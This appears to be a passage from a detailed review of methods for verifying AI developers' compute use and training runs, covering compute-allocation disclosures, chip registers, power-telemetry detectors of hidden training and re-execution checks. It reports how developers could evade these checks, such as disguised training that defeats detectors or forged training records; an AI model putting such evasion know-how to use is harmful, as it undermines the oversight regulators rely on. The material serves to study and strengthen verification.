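Lowering the bound from 1.16 to 0.34 requires knowing the chip's clock speed, which an electricity meter doesn't measure. Without it, re-execution leaves the bound at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no way to observe the clock that a verifier could deploy today. They also had to assume how well energy figures transfer from the verifier's chips to the developer's. Figures from three more A100s were within 2 to 3 percent of the first's, but nobody has measured the gap between different types of chip. The drop to 0.071 depends on what the developer is hiding. The tested pieces of a language model used about five times as much energy per operation as the least energy-intensive arithmetic, but other useful calculations might use less.

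All of this concerns single chips of one type. Kimpson and colleagues offer no bound for a whole facility, where the developer also decides how to spread work among chips. If 0.059 applied to the cluster in the example, it would leave room for 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, several times the European threshold. Because 0.059 is a share of peak capacity, it corresponds to about 15 percent of chip-hours at 40 percent utilization. Power readings therefore look more useful for measuring how long chips were busy than for counting their operations.

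### Publishing how a company divides its compute

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) relies less on physical measurements and more on company records and auditors. It proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and let third parties verify the reports. Auditors would confirm that the compute they can see was divided as claimed and that there is no other compute. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs these checks, even one that never mentions compute, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored chips. For example, to check a promise like Anthropic's 14-day delay, an auditor would have to know that none of the company's internal workloads used the new model.

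Dean and Larsen describe how such disclosures would work. The company first logs every workload in a database, measured in chip-hours. The entry for a research job lists its owner, the type of chip, the period, the code, the data sets, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. For customer requests, the company logs the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the answers later feed into training. It also keeps the transcript, unless an agreement with the customer forbids this.

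The company then converts the hours of different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and classifies the workloads using AI tools and human judgement. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest that doubtful cases should count as capabilities work, since wrongly including harmless work does less damage than missing capabilities work. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare machines, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative company, 7 percent of compute is idle and another 4 percent goes to programs that watch for misuse.

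Every two weeks, the company publishes the resulting shares, its methods, its rates for converting between chips, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an error estimate. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not label as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If mislabelled projects used a tenth of the compute reported outside capabilities research, 30 draws would include at least one of them 96 percent of the time, although someone would still have to recognise it from the description. If they used 2 percent, the chance would fall to 45 percent. An outside auditor verifies the whole disclosure.

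Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California already requires and move to financial disclosures or dedicated regulation as soon as possible. Executives could still lie, and employees could conspire without their knowledge. But a chief executive liable for the figures has a strong reason to have them checked internally first. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about work done on other companies' compute and about misclassified capabilities research, because both can happen without anyone lying outright. In an earlier proposal, AI Futures Project suggested that interviews with potential whistleblowers might be enough to verify the shares if penalties were harsh enough, though it preferred auditors with the access of a privileged employee.

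### What a 6 percent error leaves room for

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies much stronger reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. Only trials against people trying to beat the audit could show whether this projection is right.

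Suppose the 6 percent margin of error is right and applies to all the company's compute. In the 100,000-chip example, that is 13 million chip-hours, enough for 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilization. An undeclared run within that margin could exceed the European threshold but not come near the Californian one. The margin grows with the company's total compute. With a million chips, 6 percent would be 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and the disclosure could no longer rule out an undeclared run above California's threshold.

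The precision looks better for limits on shares of compute. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capabilities work at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in capabilities by about a year. A company that used the whole margin of error could reach 21 percent, 40 percent over the cap but still far below the 64 percent in their example of an unrestricted company. An audit this precise could therefore confirm that a large slowdown was taking place, but not that a company was giving a small share to safety research, because a company that reported 4 percent for research outside capabilities might be doing none.

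Accidental, independent errors of about 6 percent in each two-week report would partly cancel out, leaving an average error of about 2.5 percent over six reports. But a company that conceals work on purpose can skew every report in the same direction, so the average error would stay at about 6 percent.

### Wasted hours and better algorithms

An inefficient developer and a dishonest one can have the same unexplained remainder. Failed jobs and poorly written code use chip-hours without producing much, and a strict verifier gives little credit for them. Idle time adds to the remainder as well. It is 7 percent in Dean and Larsen's example, which already exceeds a 5 percent tolerance, and the verifier has to confirm that those chips really were idle.

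Baker and colleagues would reduce false alarms by assuming the best utilization that engineers achieve in practice instead of a theoretical maximum. The verifier could also help a less skilled developer reach that level, which would give a rival engineering knowledge, perhaps in return for payment. However, Baker and colleagues think efficiency can improve only a limited amount, because training runs commonly reach about half of the theoretical peak already. For the operations method, an agreement could cap how much recalculation a developer may do. This would make the account easier to balance, but a strict cap would make training considerably less efficient.

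Algorithmic progress makes fixed compute thresholds outdated and also makes an unexplained remainder more useful to a cheating developer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* adds that cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level of performance. Suppose the compute needed for a given performance halves every year. An unexplained remainder of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then be as useful next year as 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is now. To give the same assurance next year, the verifier would have to cut the tolerated remainder from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, or to 1.25 percent if the cluster had also doubled in size, and would have to keep tightening it every year after that.

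A rule that only delays large training runs faces a related problem, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". Researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, so capabilities jump when the run goes ahead. Lifland therefore wants to slow the research as well, which means accounting for thousands of small experiments in addition to the few large runs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for checks between rival states, also predicts that verifying only aggregates, such as total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, will not be enough.

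### Chips that are not in the account

Even a perfect account covers only the chips the verifier knows about. At 40 percent utilization, about 3,200 hidden chips of the kind in the example could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in 90 days.

The usual proposal is a register that tracks each chip from manufacture to disposal. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends one version, proposed as part of a deal between the United States and China. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Both countries would then know where all the chips are, without having to trust each other. Critics called this Orwellian surveillance. Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax in much the same way without making them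 expensive, and guesses that the rules would add a few percent to the price of chips. This is fairly convincing about the burden on ordinary people, who don't buy data-center chips, but less reassuring about whether the register would be complete, since controlled medicines also reach people who shouldn't have them.

Inspectors can test a register with custody checks, in which they pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. If 3,200 of 100,000 registered chips had gone elsewhere, a sample of 100 would reveal at least one missing chip about 96 percent of the time. Such checks are cheap and work well for chips that someone registered and then moved. They can't find a chip that never entered the register, because inspectors can't draw its serial number. To find unregistered chips, the verifier has to compare the register with the factory's output, and also needs evidence that chips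 written off as broken no longer work.

Smuggling makes chip records less reliable. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says there is probably a majority in both American parties for stronger enforcement against smuggling, and suggests that this would also help the United States if it sought a treaty with China. A government that helps its companies hide chips is a more serious problem, since it may control the factory, the customs office and the register. A critic of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for verification between rival states, objected that it fails if a government and its companies can build data centers without the verifier knowing. The proposal's author agreed that this was very important, but treated it as a separate problem whose solution is more political than technical.

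No new register can fully account for older chips. Shavit warned that governments may be unable to locate many of the chips already sold, and that these chips set a lower limit on the size of run that any such system can reliably detect. Older chips matter less as newer ones get faster, but this happens slowly. About 10,000 A100s, running at 40 percent utilization, could still complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. To find a cluster like that, a verifier would need satellite images, intelligence work or a tip from someone who supplied the building.

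## Telling training from other work by power and chip readings

Compute accounting estimates how much work the chips did. The verifier also wants to know what type of work it was, because unexplained chip-hours matter much more if they went into training than if the chips stood idle. Any large training run would also break some rules, such as a developer's promise that a cluster will only run finished models. Training has a physical rhythm that inference usually lacks, and in 2026 several researchers tested whether a verifier can detect this rhythm without seeing the developer's code, data or weights.

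### Why training leaves a trace

Training repeats a cycle of three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chips work out how each weight contributed to the errors. The chips then update the weights. Inference uses only forward passes. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as a forward pass, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much as just processing it. A power meter can show the timing of the phases but not this ratio, because it doesn't record how much text the model processed.

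On a single chip, the weight update stands out most, and the current dips briefly during it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) expect that the speed of the chip's memory limits this phase, which would explain the dip.

During training, the chips in a cluster share each batch and must combine their results before any of them can start the next step, so they work and wait together. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes thousands of chips swinging between near-peak and near-idle power within seconds, without averaging each other out. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second. A conventional data center runs millions of small jobs that start at different times, so its total power changes over minutes or hours. *Detection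 of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that if a developer spreads one run over several sites, the same rhythm appears at each site.

Reinforcement learning has a less distinctive pattern. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives power figures for the training of the Olmo 3 models. Chips that generated attempts drew about 600 watts each, while chips that updated the weights drew only 130 to 220 watts because they had to wait for attempts. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that the first chip to finish generating could sit idle for about 76 percent of the generation phase. A probe on a generating chip would record what looks like inference.

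### Who controls the readings

The easiest readings to collect come from the chips. Nvidia's management library, NVML, reports power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and similar quantities about once a second, without slowing the work or revealing its content. A cloud company could use these readings to check on its customers. But a developer that owns the chips also controls the software that reports the readings, and could alter the readings. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari assume that hardware protects the readings from tampering, signs them, and confirms that the monitoring software is genuine.

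An outside meter doesn't depend on the developer's software. The verifier can clamp a probe around one chip's power cables, or install a meter where electricity enters a rack or a building. The probe gives a fast, detailed signal, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to require physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring. A building meter is easier to install and guard, but it is slower and measures only the combined power of everything it supplies.

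*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026) proposes checks that don't require trusting the chip or the computer that controls it. The verifier sends the chip small tasks and times the answers, which arrive later if the chip is busy with something else. The researchers also tried a memory test on an H100, in which the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the chip's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that uses it. If the data has moved off the chip, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer.

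These tests can show that a chip is busy, but not that it is training. In the experiments, the competing work was running language models. Monfared and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates for either cooperative or uncooperative developers. A developer who wants to pass the memory test while running a large model has to accept a significant loss of speed. But the tests also disrupt an honest developer's work, because the memory test takes up most of the chip's memory and the timed tasks slow the chip's other work. The tests look most useful for chips that a developer declares idle, since those chips have memory and time to spare.

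### Four detectors

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari found no published study that gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power readings. Earlier software had recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Four experiments between June and November partly filled this gap.

Rahman and Tajdari (June) collected NVML readings from nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200 used in data centers. Their 152 workloads were 93 kinds of training (59 disguised), 40 kinds of inference and 19 other tasks, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. A program that combines the votes of 400 decision trees classified 98.2 percent of the recordings correctly. It recognised 98.9 percent of the training recordings and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the other recordings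 as training. Its accuracy on ordinary workloads was above 99 percent even on a type of chip it had no examples from.

The program needed the timing of the readings. Rahman and Tajdari also compared workloads by how many calculations they do per byte moved from memory. On that measure, 101 of 286 non-training configurations fell in the same range as training.

**A current probe (September).** Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their detector first separates AI from other work, then training from inference. It was right 97 percent of the time on models it had no examples of. The probe took about 10 million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95 percent with 38,000 a second. However, the inference runs only read prompts and never generated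 text, which chatbots spend much of their time doing.

**A facility meter (October).** In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power draw of a whole data center and looked for a rhythm of about one cycle per second. This rhythm is hard to find because it drifts. Each training step waits for the slowest chip, and steps take longer when a chip overheats or the network is congested. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of simulated runs when the average frequency held steady, but 23 percent when it drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

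They therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame, and searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = (total contrast along the path − penalties for changing frequency) ÷ number of frames

Training produces a strong line that moves slowly, so the path can follow it with little penalty. Inference produces scattered peaks, and a path that connects them is penalized for every jump. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of honest recordings raise an alarm, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter averaged over a full second, detection fell to about a third.

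**Comparison with declared work (November).** Kimpson tested the signature method with a detector that learned only from the current of one H200 doing permitted work, with no examples of training. He hid 188 bursts of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. The detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for about 8.4 of those hours, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip remains very uncertain.

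This approach depends on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm stayed on for almost all the time the chip was idle, which a verifier would notice. When he used idle time to set the alarm threshold but not to define what was normal, the detector missed all 188 bursts and raised no false alarms. Because a lack of alarms may mean the detector isn't working, inspectors have to witness the original recordings and then test the detector with training of their own, ideally closely resembling the permitted work.

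### When the developer hides the training

All four experiments also included disguised training:

| Experiment | Detection rate for disguised training | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip readings | 95 percent on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87 percent if the developer had studied the detector | not measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, current probe | at least 99 percent for three of four unfamiliar disguises; 48–88 percent for the fourth, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule | 28–69 percent slower training |
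| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated facility | at least 95 percent in 43 of 46 settings; 27 percent per five-minute window for the best disguise they found | 93 percent more compute for that disguise |
| Kimpson, declared work | at least 99.9 percent | not measured |

The averages are too optimistic, because a developer who knows the weak spot will use it. The rates of 43, 48 and 27 percent are a better guide to what a determined developer could achieve, and even these may be too high. When Rahman and Tajdari first tried disguises designed with knowledge of their detector, it caught as few as 6 percent of the recordings. It caught 43 to 87 percent after they refitted it with examples of related disguises. In real use, the detector would not yet have been refitted when a new disguise appeared. A verifier who stores the readings could run an improved detector on them later, which would help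 prove a past violation but not stop one in progress.

Gargiulo and Kulp designed their extra rule after seeing which disguise was hardest, so their 98 percent figure doesn't show how well the method would work on unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson's 99.9 percent is impressive for a detector that had no examples of training workloads, but he didn't let the developer adjust its disguises to the detector, and he left out the kind of disguise that was hardest for earlier detectors.

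The overhead is more encouraging for the verifier. Training that is 28 to 69 percent slower takes about 1.4 to 3.2 times as long, so a 29-day run would last 40 to 94 days on the same chips. A run that needed 93 percent more compute would take 56 days. The developer would also have to explain the extra chip-hours in the compute account. This overhead might discourage a company in a close race, though a government that badly wanted a particular model could probably accept it.

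It is unclear whether the penalties are as high for frontier models. Kimpson and colleagues measured the 93 percent penalty on a model with 30 million parameters. It fell to 81 percent when they tuned the model's training settings to suit the disguise. They also searched only a limited range of disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp worked with models of 4 to 21 billion parameters on a single chip.

### Three false alarms a day

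At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute window, an honest facility would set off about 2.9 false alarms a day, because a day has 288 such windows. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁸, or 94 percent. An inspector who responded to every alarm would visit almost every honest facility daily and would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

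The verifier can instead pool a day's 288 windows and investigate only when, for example, at least 10 of them raise an alarm. An honest facility would reach that threshold by chance about once in three and a half years. A hidden run that sets off alarms in 27 percent of windows would produce about 78 a day, far above the threshold.

Kimpson and colleagues use a rule that doesn't require fixing the observation period in advance. For each window, they find *p*, the share of honest windows that score at least as high, and convert it into 1 ÷ (2√*p*). A window as suspicious as the top 1 percent gives 5, and one of the least suspicious gives about 0.5. They multiply these values as the windows come in and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. For an honest facility the values average 1, so the chance of a false alarm is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000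 simulated days without a hidden run, the rule raised three false alarms.

Against the best disguise, the rule caught 44 percent of simulated runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. For almost all of the rest, watching longer with this rule wouldn't help, because the product doesn't tend to grow. The 27 percent alarm rate is an average over very different runs. Some set off alarms in most windows, while 15 of the 200 did so in 2 percent of windows or fewer, close to the 1 percent rate of an honest facility. At 2 percent, a run would reach ten alarms on only about one day in fifteen.

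Pooling therefore removes errors that vary randomly from one window to the next, but not errors that repeat. An honest facility that runs a program with a training-like rhythm will trigger the detector every day, and more data will only strengthen the false alarm. The one-in-a-thousand guarantee also assumes that windows are independent when nothing is hidden, which may not hold in a real facility where the same background work continues for weeks.

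Detectors on individual chips need their results pooled even more. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.1 percent, applied every 30 seconds, would give about 88 false alarms per chip per day. Kimpson's detector did far better, but one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would still mean more than 1,000 an hour across 10,000 chips. A large training run uses thousands of chips, so a verifier could look for many alarms at once, but thousands of chips may also be running the same harmless program and could raise false alarms together.

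### From one chip to a data center

None of these experiments tested a large training run in a working data center. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight chips in one machine, and their detector recognised at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread across several chips. They think that communication between chips makes large runs harder to hide. The physics of the power signal also suggests this. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, the rhythm of training changed the draw by only a few watts, because there were no other chips to wait for.

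The evidence for whole facilities still comes from a simulation. Its training rhythm comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), an electricity grid study in which the high-power phase takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with real measurements. Facility-scale data are proprietary, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also notes the lack of real-world data. Published descriptions differ on the shape of the signal. *Forced Oscillations* describes a drop in power when chips synchronise, while *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes* describes a brief spike. A method that follows any regular rhythm could work with either, but one that looks for a dip might not.

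Detection also depends on the size of the hidden run. In the main simulation, the run took 90 percent of the power used for AI work, and the method still caught every run in tests where the share fell to 20 percent. A run at the European threshold would need only about 3 percent of the chip-hours in the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster. The simulated honest facility contained four small training runs of about 1 percent each, and the alarm threshold was high enough that they did not trigger it. A meter for the whole building may therefore miss a run that meets the European threshold. Meters on individual rows or racks would help, because the run would make up a larger share of the power each one measures.

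Power smoothing could also weaken the training signal at the building's meter. Sudden swings in power use are bad for the grid, and *EasyRider* proposes equipment to even them out, which a data center could install for legitimate reasons. The verifier would then need a meter between this equipment and the chips, or one on the equipment itself, since the equipment's power flow would follow the rhythm of training.

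Detectors also don't transfer reliably from one experiment to another. Kimpson tried Gargiulo and Kulp's two published detectors on his own recordings from the same type of chip. One flagged every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other rarely made that mistake but entirely missed one of the hidden training runs. Normal work also changes over time. When Kimpson took his reference recordings from a single day, his detector wrongly flagged 29 percent of text generation on other days. A commercial data center serves many models to changing numbers of customers, and nobody has tested how many reference recordings a detector would need there.

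### From "training" to "prohibited run"

An alarm may not mean that training took place. Kimpson and colleagues tested three detectors on recordings of five kinds of work that only resembled training, including a scientific program with a similar cycle and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Each detector classed at least 97 percent of the recordings as training. Ordinary jobs, such as running a large batch of evaluations overnight, might also be mistaken for training.

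An alarm from Kimpson's November detector means only that the chip did something the developer hadn't declared. The detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared scientific computing. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation. The developer may have made an honest mistake or needed to change its plans.

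Even if the chips really were training, the verifier would have to find out whether the run was allowed. Most rules permit some training, such as fine-tuning or runs below a compute threshold, and these have a rhythm too. The verifier would have to work out which run produced the signal and how large that run was, but Kimpson and colleagues showed that total energy limits the amount of hidden work only loosely. The rhythm also wouldn't distinguish the product model, the safety experiment and the research model in the earlier example, since all three go through the same phases.

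These detectors are therefore best suited to clusters where the developer has promised to do no training, since any confirmed training there is a violation, whatever its purpose. But finding no training at such a site would not rule out capabilities work, because chips that generate training data for a model elsewhere are only doing inference. Where training is allowed, an alarm gives the verifier a reason to ask for the code, data and checkpoints of whatever was running at that time and place.

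## Checking that the declared run produced the model

A verifier who has the code, data and checkpoints of a declared run still has to confirm that the code and data produced the checkpoints. In re-execution, the verifier repeats randomly chosen pieces of the run and checks whether the results match those claimed. This is the main technical test of the first of the four claims, that the declared work took place as described. Compute accounting also depends on that claim.

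Training the whole model again would cost as much as the original run and might not show whether the declared run produced the model. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that two honest runs of the same procedure end with different, equally valid models if they start from different random weights. Short stretches of training are more predictable, because a few steps from the same starting weights, with the same examples in the same order, give almost the same result every time.

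### The protocol step by step

Proposals differ in detail, but a complete protocol looks roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the code, the random seeds, and the data in the order in which the model will see it. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint. Changing a single character of the data would change the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the data from it.
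2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at fixed intervals, which divide the run into segments. Each checkpoint includes the optimizer state, the running averages that influence the next update. The developer commits to these too.
3. After the developer has committed to the whole run, a public source of randomness selects the segments to check.
4. For each selected segment, the developer hands over the checkpoints at both ends and the data used in between. The verifier confirms that they match the commitments.
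5. The verifier repeats the segment on machines it trusts and compares the resulting weights with those in the end checkpoint.
6. The verifier also confirms that each segment starts where the previous one ended, that the first starts from the committed weights, and that the last ends at the finished model.

The developer can arrange the fingerprints in a tree, where each one covers those below it and the top one covers the whole run. The developer can then reveal one segment and prove that it belongs to the run without revealing the others.

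The segments have to be chosen after the developer has made its commitments, because a developer who knew which ones the verifier would check could run only those honestly. Without the last step, all the segments could be genuine but belong to a different model.

Step 5 is difficult between rivals because the verifier's machines receive the developer's secret weights and training data, so the developer has to trust those machines too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using a data center that all parties consider secure, but calls such infrastructure "a tall order".

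### Why reproducing the record is not enough

A useful record has two properties. First, someone who repeats a segment of the training gets the claimed result. Second, the record is hard to produce without doing the declared training. Without the second property, a developer could construct a record that passes every check even though the model came from somewhere else.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced the idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model by letting the real owner show that it had done the work of training. They concluded from their analysis and experiments that forging a record takes at least as much work as training. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later researchers found ways to forge a record with less work. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed two unsolved problems: making proof-of-learning robust against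 adversaries and scaling it to the largest models.

Even the original claim would be too weak for some rules. A thief who wants to pass off a stolen model as their own gains little if forging the record costs as much as training, but a developer hiding forbidden data may be willing to pay more than an honest run would have cost. The verifier therefore needs assurance that such a developer could not afford to produce a false record. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool re-execution as an open problem.

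In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a kind of evidence that requires fewer resources. According to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), it relies on the fact that language models temporarily overfit to text they have just been trained on, so checkpoints show roughly the order in which the data was used. This can support a developer's claim to have used the declared data, but it can't reliably detect additional data left out of the declaration.

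### How many segments to check

If a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

For a run of 10,000 segments, this gives:

| Segments checked | 1 percent false | 0.1 percent false | A single false segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| 300 | 95 percent | 26 percent | 3 percent |
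| 3,000 | almost 100 percent | 95 percent | 26 percent |

The formula allows the verifier to draw the same segment more than once. If the verifier never repeats a segment, its chances are slightly better, and with 3,000 checks it has a 30 percent chance of finding a single false segment.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* stresses that the number of checks needed for a given level of assurance doesn't grow with the amount of compute. Three hundred checks are enough to catch a run in which 1 percent of the segments are false, whether it has 10,000 segments or 10 million. If it has 10,000, the checks repeat 3 percent of the training. For the earlier example of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, 300 chips could do this in a month, while repeating the whole run in that time would take 10,000.

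Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for each check but require more checkpoints. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026). Ten thousand checkpoints would therefore take up about 8.1 petabytes, before counting optimizer states.

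Random checks work well for rules that a developer can only break on a large scale, but they are weak against a small, targeted violation. A change made in a single false segment can survive into the finished model, because all later training builds on the weights from that segment. To find that segment with 95 percent probability, the verifier would have to repeat 95 percent of the run, even if it never checked a segment twice.

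For this reason, some designs add tests that need little enough computation to run on every segment or even every training step. For example, the verifier can check that the fingerprints connect or that the weights changed by a plausible amount. In the experiments below, how much these tests add depends on the kind of violation.

### Why honest results differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and sometimes on which part of the chip finishes first. Training carries these small differences forward from step to step.

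An exact comparison would therefore reject honest developers' results. The verifier could instead accept results within a set distance of the claimed weights. But *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance reduces a huge set of weights to one number, so many different checkpoints can fall within the tolerance. Longer segments make this worse because honest results drift further apart, so the verifier has to allow a larger distance.

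In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Qwen3-4B, an openly available language model with 4 billion parameters. They simulated a developer who knew the tolerance and tried to change the model's answers to 100 chosen examples without exceeding it. When the verifier compared weights after every step, no attempts succeeded. With 400 steps between comparisons, 31 percent succeeded, and with 2,000 steps, all did.

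The alternative is to make the arithmetic repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that fixing the order of operations slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. This can be harder for larger models, because when developers split individual layers across several chips, current deterministic settings reduce the bandwidth for exchanging the results by 64 to 89 percent.

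*A system overview* suggests an approach that needs fewer resources. The developer records whatever affects rounding, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the batch sizes, and the verifier imitates the original order of operations, on different hardware if necessary. Its author has demonstrated this for inference with Qwen3-4B, using software that he had not yet optimized for speed. In training, the verifier would also have to reproduce the backward pass and the exchange of results between chips.

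### Three recent systems

Researchers published three re-execution systems in 2026, for different users. Su and colleagues want to protect customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. Liu and Sharma want researchers to be able to trust published results, and Nguyen and colleagues want scientists to be able to verify each other's training runs.

| System | Largest model tested | Cost | False alarms |
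|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 4 billion parameters, with only 25 million being trained in most tests | 14 percent more compute, with 5 percent of segments checked | up to 1.1 percent of honest segments |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | up to 19 percent more time and 11 percent more memory, with 1 percent of updates replayed | none, by design |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5 million parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining | 0 to 4.4 percent of honest runs |

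**Comparing gradients.** Su and colleagues compare gradients, which gives more detail than the distance between weights. A gradient lists how much, and in which direction, each weight should change to reduce the model's errors on a batch of examples. The verifier calculates it twice, once with the developer's end checkpoint and once with its own. It then sorts the differences by size and checks about two dozen points along the list, from the smallest to the largest, each against its own limit. This can reveal a large change to a few weights even if the average hardly changes. Su and colleagues set the limits by repeating honest training on ten types of chip, then tripled them for safety.

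With these limits, the system caught every segment in which the developer had taken one of four kinds of shortcut. It didn't detect tampering by the developer who knew the tolerance, but no attempt succeeded, even with 2,000 steps between comparisons. Changes small enough to pass were too small to alter the chosen answers.

These results apply only to segments that the verifier checks. In the example that Su and colleagues price, a run has a million steps in 500 segments, and a committee of five checks 25 of them. If five of the segments were false, the committee would find at least one only about 23 percent of the time. To compensate, Su and colleagues have the cloud company pay a deposit of about $493, which it loses if a segment fails the check. That could deter a company that wants to save on computing costs, but it won't deter a state that wants a forbidden model.

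False alarms also become more likely as the number of checks grows. In most tests the tripled limits produced hardly any, but limits calibrated on one data set wrongly rejected 1.1 percent of honest segments from another. At that rate, an honest developer facing 300 checks would have a 96 percent chance of failing at least one. The verifier therefore has to calibrate its limits on the declared data, and should probably respond to a single mismatch by repeating the segment on other machines before accusing the developer.

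**Fingerprinting every update.** Liu and Sharma's software records a fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, along with fingerprints of the optimizer state and the data. To do this quickly, it first condenses the weights into a much smaller set of numbers. If someone swaps the weights between two updates, the fingerprint taken after the first update won't match the one taken before the second. In tests on a model with 100 million parameters, the software almost always detected such swaps. It also detected every attempt to alter a finished model, even though the attacker knew how the fingerprint worked.

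A connected chain doesn't prove that each update followed the declared procedure, so the software also replays about 1 percent of the updates. This gives it about a 1 percent chance of catching a single false update, but about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one if there are 300. In practice, it almost always detected data substitutions as large as those that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model.

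The replay takes place on the developer's own chips, right after the original update, which largely avoids the rounding problem. But the software that checks the results also runs on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't copy, change or imitate it. That assumption seems reasonable for the public leaderboard of research results they built, but a government that controlled the machines could put much more effort into breaking the software.

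**Statistics and spot checks.** Nguyen and colleagues tested how much a low-compute check on every step helps. The verifier trains a reference model, then compares statistics from each step of the submitted run, such as gradient size, with those from the reference run. It also repeats ten 50-step segments of the submitted run. Over 1,620 runs, the full system rejected every run in which the developer had tampered with the gradients or corrupted the training data throughout.

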